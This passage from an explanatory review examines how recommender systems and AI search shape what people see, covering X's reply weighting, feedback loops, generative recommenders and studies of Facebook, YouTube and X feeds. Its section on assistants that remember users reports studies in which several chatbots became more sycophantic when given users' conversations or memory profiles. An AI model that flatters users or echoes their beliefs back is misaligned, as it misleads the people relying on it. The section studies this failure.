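The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues had 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, there were only about 65. The 27-fold weight also dates from more than a year before the data. They say that their findings fit the explanation but that a causal experiment still has to test it. Researchers could do this by giving randomly chosen users a feed with a lower reply weight and checking whether the mismatch shrinks.

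The difference between the parties was more robust. In a second round of the study, the correlation was again about −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans. X's ranking may therefore have worked against the stated values of Democrats only. One possible reason is that Democrats more often reply to posts they oppose. Another is that the most popular posts on X already expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so any model trained on overall engagement would lean that way. Epstein told 404 Media that the data could not settle the question (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). A later section covers the separate question of whether the feed also favours one party's posts.

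Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which publicised the paper, claims that people react more often to posts they oppose than to posts they like. The paper's figures contradict this, because likes and reposts were far more common than replies and matched people's values fairly well. The problem would be much harder to fix if most engagement were hostile, but a company could reduce it considerably by changing how much replies count.

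X says it has made a similar change. 404 Media reported that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying that X no longer favours replies as it once did. Bier confirmed that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of what users call ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies led to more of it. Bier said that in July X gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

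The change in the code is smaller. According to JOPR, it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, making it four times as large. It applies only to original posts, and only when the viewer and the poster follow each other. An infuriating post by a stranger keeps its full reply weight and ranks lower only if friends' posts overtake it. The change could still push such posts out of the top of the feed for someone whose friends post often, but it would do less for someone with few such friends. The study's data are from 2024, so they can't be used to test Bier's tenfold figure.

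X has also begun to target posts that push people to reply. Mick reports that Grok, X's language model, labels these posts and that, according to X's documentation, predicted replies to them no longer count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that this was live because one switch is missing from the public code.

### Quick choices and considered ones

People often act on a feed in ways they would not endorse on reflection, and replies are one example. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked users to compare posts from Twitter's engagement-based feed with posts from a chronological one. Users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, but not its political posts, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people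 on the platform longer. More time spent on a feed can therefore accompany lower satisfaction, at least for politics.

An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People found the first kind more tempting and more enjoyable, but they felt that the second kind made better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for a service that provided it. A company that judges its ranker by clicks would miss this, because people click more on the recommendations they value less.

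Quick choices can also build group bias into a feed. Psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, even among people who don't want to discriminate. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) argued that an algorithm trained on snap decisions will treat this automatic bias as a preference. In a laboratory experiment, they found that more automatic choices led to more biased algorithms.

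The researchers then audited two Facebook systems in the United States and India. People scroll through posts in the News Feed quickly, but usually think a little before they accept a suggestion from "People You May Know", which recommends new friends. The News Feed was biased against people from other groups. For example, it was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no such bias in the friend suggestions. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the audit alone can't prove that speed caused the difference, but its findings match the laboratory result.

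Ranking can turn a user's slight, automatic preference for one group into the near-total exclusion of another group's posts. Suppose a hurried user clicks on 20 per cent of posts by friends from their own group and 15 per cent of posts by friends from another. If the model predicted exactly these rates and had no other information about the posts, it would rank every post from the first group above every post from the second. A feed with room for 20 posts might then include none from the second group, although the user would have clicked on them three-quarters as often. Real models use much more information, which softens the effect, but sorting still favours posts with a small, consistent advantage.

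Companies could give more weight to slower actions, such as following an account or saving an article for later. This would reduce the influence of reflexes, but the PNAS results suggest that effort is not a reliable sign of approval. Replies were the worst guide to people's values, even though writing one takes longer than tapping a heart. Companies could also ask users directly what they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) ranks posts according to users' stated values, an approach that a later section examines.

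### Language models as rankers

Phoenix has the architecture of a language model, but it works as an ordinary ranking model and learns from people's actions. When a general-purpose language model picks the best document from a list, its choice can depend on the order of the list, much as summarisers slightly favour the first article they are given. X avoided this problem by having Phoenix score each candidate post without access to the others, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the batch.

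A language model that reads posts or web pages can also favour certain kinds of text before it has any data on users. X uses Grok's labels to filter and rank posts. If Grok wrongly labelled posts in one dialect as fishing for replies, those posts would lose points even if readers responded to them as they do to other posts. Outsiders would struggle to find such a fault. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the live system depends on models, lists or settings that X had not released. They could see which labels Grok attaches to a post, but not the instructions or model weights that produce them.

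Researchers have looked most closely at whether AI search favours machine-written text. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's AI Overviews on topics where bad information can harm a person's health or finances. The Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even among pages with the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not in the search results.

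That finding may have causes other than a preference for machine-written prose. AI-generated pages may answer questions more directly, or match the extra queries that Google's model creates from the user's question. It is also hard to be certain who or what wrote a page. Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by giving a system a fixed set of documents to choose from. Grossman and colleagues cite several in which AI-based retrieval favoured AI-generated text, and one in which it favoured politically biased text. The preference for AI-generated text therefore seems real in the laboratory, but its size in live search is uncertain.

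The opposite risk is that a model favours familiar sources because it has seen famous websites far more often in training, but the evidence from Google mostly suggests otherwise. Grossman and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared the pages cited in AI Overviews with the first page of ordinary results. On average, 18 per cent of the pages in either list appeared in both. The Overviews were less likely to cite popular websites or those of governments and educational institutions. However, they cited Google's own sites more often, which could reflect familiarity, a commercial interest or the usefulness of YouTube videos.

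Whether this makes the sources worse depends on the query. Grossman and colleagues found that AI search relied on less credible sources than ordinary search did for sensitive queries, such as political ones. Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches, described earlier, found that the sites cited in Overviews were on average more credible than those on the first page as a whole. The two audits used different queries, so both results may be right.

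Publishers' decisions account for some of the tilt. Websites that block Google's AI crawler, which collects pages for its AI products, appeared less often in Overviews, even though Overviews could still access their content. Reputable publishers often restrict such crawlers, according to Grossman and colleagues, so Overviews can use worse sources even if the language model has no bias towards them. Overviews also varied more than ordinary results when the researchers repeated a query. Tests for bias towards particular sources therefore need to run the same search several times, because a source missing from one answer may appear in the next.

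## How feedback loops narrow what a system shows

A biased ranking model puts today's posts in a poor order and also determines which data it will learn from next. Suppose a news app shows a reader ten stories and the reader taps three. The app logs which stories the reader tapped and which they passed over, then retrains its ranking model on the log overnight. The new model picks the next morning's ten stories. Because the log covers only stories the app showed, each round adds the most data about the kinds of story the model already favoured.

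### A narrower feed with the same taste

In a simple example with two topics, a user clicks on 60 per cent of the posts they see about topic A and 40 per cent of those about topic B. The system starts by showing both topics equally, then gives each topic a share of the feed equal to its share of the clicks in the previous round.

In a feed of 100 posts, the first round produces 30 clicks on A (50 × 0.6) and 20 on B (50 × 0.4), so A gets 60 per cent of the next feed. That feed produces 36 clicks on A and 16 on B, and A's share rises to 36 ÷ 52, or 69 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of A, meaning A's share divided by B's, by the same number:

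new odds = old odds × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = old odds × 1.5

After five rounds the odds are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which gives A a share of 7.6 ÷ 8.6, or about 88 per cent.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of the feed | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 98% |

The user's taste never changed. They would still click on 40 per cent of B posts if the system showed them. But when A posts fill 88 per cent of the feed, they get 92 per cent of the clicks, and an engineer reading the log could easily conclude that the user cares about little else.

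The example assumes that the user's click rates stay the same however many A posts they have just seen, and that clicks match those rates exactly. It also assumes that the system learns only from the last round, counts raw clicks and never shows extra B posts to test the user's interest. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the system learned from all past rounds instead, A would have about 71 per cent of the feed after five rounds, though its share would keep rising. If the system divided each topic's clicks by the number of times it appeared, A's share would stay at 60 per cent. The narrowing would also slow if the user grew tired of A.

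A user who likes two topics equally could still end up seeing only one of them. Real clicks vary by chance, and a few chance clicks in one round change what the system shows in the next.

### Three things that can change

In the two-topic example only the model's output narrows, which produces a filter bubble. Two other loops can run at the same time. A user who sees mostly A may develop more of a taste for it and start clicking on 70 per cent of A posts instead of 60. Producers may also notice that A gets shown and make more of it.

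Engineers can fix the model's feedback loop by correcting the click data, but this would not reverse changes in taste that have already happened. It also would not help much if most of the people who wrote about B had given up.

### When taste shifts as well

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, built a mathematical model of drifting taste. A user has an interest score for each item or topic, and the score sets the chance of a click:

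chance of a click = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, a score of 1 means 73 per cent and a score of −1 means 27 per cent. An item's score rises by a small step when the user clicks on it and falls by the same step when they see it but ignore it.

With a step of 0.01 and a score of 1, the expected change each time the item appears is

0.01 × 0.73 − 0.01 × 0.27 = +0.0046

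At a score of −1 it is −0.0046. Mild likes and dislikes therefore tend to grow into strong ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that if steps are limited in size and the drift away from the middle doesn't fade, interest in an item that the system keeps showing will move towards one extreme and never come back. They call this degeneration.

The proof assumes that clicking on something makes people like it more. If each click instead left the user slightly bored with the topic, the expected change would have the opposite sign and pull the score back towards zero. Both reactions are familiar, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that designers typically don't know how real users' interests change.

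If users' interests do drift towards extremes, the recommender affects how quickly. The researchers simulated five recommenders, each showing a user five items per round for 5,000 rounds. Recommenders that knew the user's reactions in advance drove interests to extremes faster than those that had to learn from clicks, so a more accurate model can do more harm. Choosing items at random produced the slowest drift but did not prevent degeneration. Adding some randomness to an accurate model usually helps, although it can make things worse by uncovering the items the user is most likely to get hooked on.

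The only full protection in this model is to limit how often the user sees each item, which requires a steady supply of new items. A news app has plenty of new stories, but if the drift concerns whole topics, new stories about the same topic don't protect against it.

Opinions can drift in a similar way. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues with one user and a simple recommender. The recommendations made the user's opinions more extreme, which increased engagement. This shift would improve the performance of a system trained on engagement, even if nobody intended it.

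### Simulations that retrain the model

Formal models usually involve one user and a few equations. Simulations can include thousands of users and real recommenders, which the researchers retrain as the simulated users make choices.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real histories on Amazon and Last.fm. Each simulated person took some choices from a recommender and made the rest alone. When the researchers fixed the level of reliance on recommendations and followed the same people over time, the range of things each person consumed shrank, whichever recommender they used. Comparing different people at the end of the simulation could suggest that recommenders broaden taste, because people who relied more on recommendations could appear to have consumed a wider range of things than people who relied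 on them less.

The simulated people may have caused some of this narrowing themselves. When they chose alone, 40 per cent of their options came from their own past favourites and another 40 per cent from items popular with everyone. Even so, the study shows that comparing users at one moment can be misleading, because a heavy user of recommendations may have a broader range than a light user while both ranges are getting narrower.

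Most research of this kind concerns recommenders that give each item a score. Generative recommenders instead represent each item as a short sequence of codes and produce a recommendation one code at a time, much as a language model produces words. The first code narrows the choice to a broad group of items, and later codes narrow it to one.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative recommenders with two traditional ones on Amazon data. The researchers simulated 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys and games, using a language model to play each buyer from a real purchase history. In each of 15 rounds, every buyer chose one of five products shown, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the buyers' choices.

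The researchers measured how similar buyers' lists became by dividing the number of products that two lists shared by the number of distinct products across the two lists. Two lists of five with one product in common score 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. The researchers also measured how concentrated exposure was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all products get equal exposure and close to 1 when a few products get nearly all of it.

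| Recommender | Type | Overlap after 15 rounds, office products | Overlap after 15 rounds, toys | Concentration, toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing than traditional ones. The results for office products support this, and the range of product categories on each buyer's list also shrank fastest with the traditional systems. The results for toys are less clear. OneRec ended with the highest overlap of the four, and both generative systems concentrated exposure on a small set of products from the start. Concentration rose with every recommender on both datasets.

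Generative systems can also narrow in a way that isn't visible in product lists. For office products, TIGER's ten most common first codes accounted for 27 per cent of its recommendations in the first round and 86.6 per cent in the last. It was sending most buyers to the same few broad groups of products, though it still varied the products within each group. Larger models kept more of their codes in use. After 15 rounds of recommending toys, a version of OneRec with 3 billion parameters still used 129 of 256 first codes, while a version with half a billion used 63.

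### Language-model output in the training data

When a language model supplies part of the training data, its mistakes enter the feedback loop along with users' clicks. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) tested three ways developers use language models in recommenders: to write profiles of users and items, to invent extra user choices where data are scarce, and to pick the recommendations. They used data on films, books and local businesses, and ran each system for five periods. After each period, they added the recommended items to users' histories and retrained the system.

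The language model inferred users' profiles from their film histories, and the profiles were often wrong. The inferred occupation did not match the record for 93 per cent of users, the age group for 74 per cent and the gender for 25 per cent. The model described many users as film critics, an occupation that does not appear in the dataset. Retraining did not correct the occupation errors, and the error rate was still above 93 per cent after five periods.

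When a language model picked the recommendations itself, 4 to 13 per cent of them were not in the data. A shop can discard products it doesn't stock, but a false profile is harder to catch because a film lover wrongly profiled as a critic still gets plausible recommendations. Systems that used generated profiles or invented choices also recommended more popular items than people had actually chosen, and this gap generally widened over time.

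Park and colleagues call their main setting a stress test because it counts every recommendation as something the user consumed. They also ran a milder version in which half of the added items were things people had really chosen. In the film data, the system that picked items directly found a smaller proportion of what users went on to watch in the stress test, a fall of up to 6 per cent. In the milder version, that proportion rose by 24 per cent. Real choices therefore seem to help the system keep recommending what people want, although the biases and false profiles remained in a weaker form.

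The researchers also suggest that the system came to rely on its own earlier output. They looked at which item in a user's history the model weighted most heavily when choosing the next recommendation. For 86 to 92 per cent of users, it was one the system had added. The share fell to between 45 and 65 per cent when half of the added items were users' real choices. But that change also halved the number of machine-chosen items, so the model may have been favouring recent items, whatever their origin.

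### What simulated users leave out

In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, each buyer had to choose one of five products in every round, even if none appealed. A real customer could search for something else, buy nothing or hear about a product from a friend, and each of these would bring in information that the recommender had not selected.

Language models probably also make the simulated buyers too consistent. The researchers gave each simulated buyer a written summary of a customer's interests and used a setting that makes the model return the same answer to the same input. A model told to act as someone who loves craft kits may choose them more reliably than the customer did, and so strengthen the feedback loop.

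Yang and colleagues did not check their simulated choices against real ones, and they ran each configuration only once, so some differences between the systems may be due to chance. They advise against using the results to estimate how severe narrowing is in reality. Simulations are more useful for comparing designs under identical conditions, or for showing that a mechanism can work. Measuring the mechanism's strength requires field experiments with real users, which the next section covers.

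### Producers learn what gets shown

Changes in the feed can also change what people write. In the two-topic example, B posts at first attract two-thirds as many clicks as A posts, but after five rounds they attract only about one-eleventh as many. A writer who depends on clicks therefore has good reason to switch to A. Once enough writers have switched, even a corrected ranking model will have few B posts to recommend.

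Creators try to work out what algorithms reward. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reviews research in which some creators concluded that recommenders favour provocative posts and adjusted their own accordingly. Some also believed that toxic comments help a post spread. Even mistaken beliefs about the algorithm can change what people post. According to research cited in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of custom feeds on the social network Bluesky, pressure to rank well makes different creators' content more alike.

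This loop requires no retraining. *CHASE* (2026) simulated it with one language model that ranked documents by fixed criteria and a second that repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher. A third model independently judged their quality. Across six subject areas, the features that helped a document rank higher became less related to its quality as the rewriting continued, though the pattern varied considerably by subject. Rewriting software can adapt faster than most human authors and focus more narrowly on ranking, and the researchers warn that existing search engines may not produce the same effect.

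Ranking can also improve the quality of posts while reducing the number of people who make them. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses an economic model to analyse creators' incentives. If a platform shows viewers anything in their favourite category, regardless of quality, creators gain little from extra effort. If it sets a minimum quality for exposure, capable creators do just enough to meet it and less capable ones stop posting.

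In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that these incentives could be harmful even if ranked feeds have little short-term effect on users' beliefs. An experiment that gives some users a different feed for a few months would probably miss the harm, because both groups would still be reading posts by the same producers. To detect it, researchers would have to follow what people post over a long period or compare whole platforms.

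### Assistants that remember the user

Chatbots usually adapt to a person without retraining. As The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, explains, the software often adds saved memories, earlier conversations and custom instructions to each new request. This stored information creates a feedback loop. When a user mentions a theory they favour, the assistant saves it and treats it as true in later answers. If the user accepts those answers, the answers become part of the history that shapes the next ones.

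Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warned early on that personalised language models could reinforce people's biases in this way. They were concerned partly because such models already showed sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or adopt their views.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether models become more sycophantic when they know more about a user, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, presented at CHI 2026. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without these conversations as context. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the researchers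 counted an answer as sycophantic if it found no fault at all with the poster.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
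| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

A memory profile is a short summary of what a model has learned about a user. For three of the models, it increased sycophancy far more than the full conversations did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Unrelated conversations from another dataset also made three models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, so some of the effect does not depend on knowing the user.

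In a separate test on politics, participants rated on a four-point scale how closely two models' explanations of policy matched their own views. Access to the conversation history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a participant's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing.

The study tested only one part of the loop, how stored context affects answers. It did not test whether agreeable answers changed what the students believed or asked next. The researchers also used a simple method to build profiles because they had no access to the memory features of commercial chatbots. Companies have since released newer models. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that sycophancy need not increase with context.

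### Models that learn from everyone

A system's memory of each user could confine that user to their own views. If a company trains one model on everybody's conversations, the feedback loop could instead draw the whole population towards the same view. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could leave people permanently confident in false beliefs.

Feedback loops narrow what a system shows through double counting. Suppose a user believes that a local river is 40 kilometres long and tells a chatbot. The model learns this from the user and others, and later reports a figure close to 40. The user takes the answer as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the model then learns from that greater confidence.

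Whether the error grows depends on trust. In the formal model, many people each make their own noisy measurements of some quantity and exchange beliefs with one language model, but not with each other. The group locks in a false value if

number of people × the model's trust in each person × each person's trust in the model > 1

A trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. With 100 people and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the product of the three numbers is exactly 1. If either kind of trust is any higher, the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer, even though new measurements keep arriving.

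A model would probably give each person less weight as the number of users grew, so this low threshold may be less alarming than it looks for a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues make a similar point, that a reader may give less weight to a poll of 5 million people than to a talk with five friends. The result also depends on people overlooking that the chatbot has learned from them. Fact-checking and model training that doesn't rely on human opinion would work against lock-in.

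The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents with opinions on a social or political question repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was those opinions. On all four questions tested, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the range. The agents had no other source of information, which makes convergence much more likely than it would be among real people.

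Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between real users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages, and checked whether the trend changed when a new version replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

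They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The data record only what people typed, and a new version of a chatbot might change what people use it for without changing their opinions. The double-counting mechanism is plausible, but these data are not enough to show that it has changed what people think.

### Polarisation without a ranking model

Fixing the ranking model may achieve little if people sort themselves into like-minded groups anyway. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make this objection in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, using a simulated social network. They gave 500 language-model agents the characteristics of respondents to an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, about 92 per cent of follow links connected agents on the same political side, and the most popular tenth of agents had 75 to 80 per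 cent of all followers.

Larooij and Törnberg say these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms, but their basic network included a simple form of ranking. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the agent did not follow, and the software favoured posts with many reposts. Their chronological version, which filled those places with the newest posts instead, is a better test of the objection.

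In this simulation, removing the preference for popular posts spread attention more evenly. The most-followed account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. The change did not reduce political sorting, and it strengthened the link between extreme views and influence, possibly because extreme posts stood out more.

The clusters came from a loop in the agents' own choices. A repost introduces an agent to a new account, the agent follows it if the two agree, and the new account's reposts introduce more accounts of the same kind. This creates an echo chamber without a filter bubble. Language models may exaggerate the effect, because an agent told to act as a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real voter would. But real users also choose whom to follow, so a chronological feed can still be one-sided.

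The researchers tried five other changes to the network. Showing agents more posts from the other side had little effect. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning reduced political sorting the most, but about 87 per cent of follow links still connected agents on the same political side.

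## Evidence on whether feeds create echo chambers

In a simulation, researchers can start a feed from scratch and record every step of its narrowing. On a real platform, most people had used a ranked feed for years before anybody studied them. This complicates any test of the popular belief that feeds trap people in echo chambers, which combines three separate claims:

- Feeds show people mostly content they agree with.
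- Ranking causes this.
- The content changes people's opinions.

Any one of these claims could be true without the next. Researchers can test the first just by recording what is in people's feeds. To test the second, they have to estimate what the same people would see without ranking. Testing the third requires an experiment that changes some people's feeds but not others'.

### How much agreement people see

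The broadest data come from Facebook. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what American adults saw there in the summer of 2020, when the platform had 231 million monthly users in the US. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers classed friends, pages and groups as liberal at 0.4 or below, conservative at 0.6 or above, and neither in between.

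The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources, and a slightly larger share got less than a quarter. These figures depend on who posted the content, whatever its subject, so a conservative cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content for a conservative user. Only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw was political.

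Political posts on X were more one-sided, at least for Democrats. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in some users' feeds for the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, described below. About 91 per cent of the political posts in Democrats' ranked feeds were liberal. In the ranked feeds of Republicans and independents, whom the researchers grouped together, 54 per cent of the political posts were conservative.

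*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning, and the researchers then recorded what YouTube recommended. The first video on the homepage was left-leaning 77 per cent of the time for accounts that had watched very left-wing videos, and right-leaning 82 per cent of the time for those that had watched very right-wing ones. Across the first eight recommendations, these figures fell to 57 and 69 per cent. Few real people watch only one side's politics, so a typical viewer would probably see a wider mix.

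The first claim is therefore partly true. Many people see more from their own side than from the other, but a feed with almost no opposing or neutral content is unusual.

### Whether ranking is the cause

Because people mostly follow others like themselves, researchers isolate the effect of ranking by comparing a user's ranked feed with their chronological one.

On X, ranking gave Democrats slightly more political posts from the other side. About 95 per cent of the political posts in their chronological feeds were liberal, compared with 91 per cent in their ranked feeds. Among Republicans and independents, ranking raised the conservative share from 52 to 54 per cent. Posts by political activists were an exception, because the algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side in both groups.

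Facebook's ranking narrowed the feed somewhat more. According to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023), a chronological feed contained significantly more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Liu, Hu and colleagues reviewed this research in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) and concluded that personalisation explains some, but not most, of the like-minded content on Facebook.

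YouTube has no simple chronological equivalent, since much of what people watch comes from recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, therefore built a comparison from the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right channels:

1. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched, so that YouTube had the same information about each account.
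2. One account went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three ignored the person's choices and followed recommendations. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from that sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second test, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

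These results are compatible with the audit by Haroon and colleagues, since YouTube can recommend mostly right-wing videos to a right-wing viewer and still recommend fewer of them than that viewer would choose. But the real viewing histories are an imperfect measure of what people would watch without an algorithm, because earlier recommendations had probably influenced some of those choices.

Neither audit found strong evidence of a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. Haroon and colleagues had their accounts follow 20 "up next" suggestions in a row. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average like-minded video moved only from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing ones. Channels that promoted conspiracy theories or extremist views never exceeded 2.5 per cent of recommendations, yet about a third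 of accounts encountered at least one. Small chances add up over a long session. With a 2.5 per cent chance at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one such recommendation is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 per cent. Both audits took place after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so they can't show whether earlier accusations against it were right.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

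Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta employees began a set of experiments on whether feeds affect opinions. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

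Nyhan and colleagues kept Facebook's ranked feed but lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups for some of their 23,377 participants. Over three months, content from like-minded sources averaged 36.2 per cent of these users' feeds, against 53.7 per cent in the control group. Content from sources on the other side made up less than half of the difference, and content from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed made up the rest. These users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

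None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects above 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warned that an increase might have had a stronger effect.

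In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later challenged the chronological experiment. They pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes, although they affected the ranked feed used as its control. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent during this period.

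The changes affect one finding in particular. In the original experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological share is set at 100, the ranked share was 59.1. Without a 24 per cent cut, it would have been

59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78

so the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content, but by 22 per cent instead of 41. This is only a rough estimate. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the drop began on election day, almost halfway through the experiment.

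The dispute also bears on the null result for attitudes, though less directly. The researchers compared a chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked feed. A comparison with Facebook's normal feed might have given a different result, though no data show that it would have. The experiment on like-minded sources is less affected by this problem, because participants in both groups had ranked feeds. Bagchi and colleagues also concluded more broadly that a company could change its algorithm during a study to improve its image, and outsiders might never know.

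### Twenty minutes of slanted videos

Liu and colleagues built their own site that looked like YouTube so that they would not depend on a platform. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose up to four more from real YouTube recommendations. Each time, some participants saw four suggestions of which three had the same political leaning as the video they had just watched, while the others saw an even split.

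The slanted suggestions raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered that share among conservatives by 12 points. Opinions barely changed. In one experiment, conservatives became slightly more conservative on the minimum wage, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderates who started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. Most other effects on attitudes were indistinguishable from zero.

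The fourth experiment tested directly for a rabbit-hole effect. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and both kinds had the same effect on their opinions. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, so the method could detect persuasion.

The sessions lasted about 23 minutes on average, much longer than in most laboratory studies of persuasion but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. The results make it unlikely that slanted recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people, but they don't rule out a slow effect, or a strong effect on a small group of susceptible viewers.

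### Switching X's algorithm on and off

These experiments all studied either a short exposure or the removal of something people had experienced for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. They ran their experiment on X, without the company's cooperation, in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Of the 4,965 active American users who completed it, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 1,206 had been using the chronological one.

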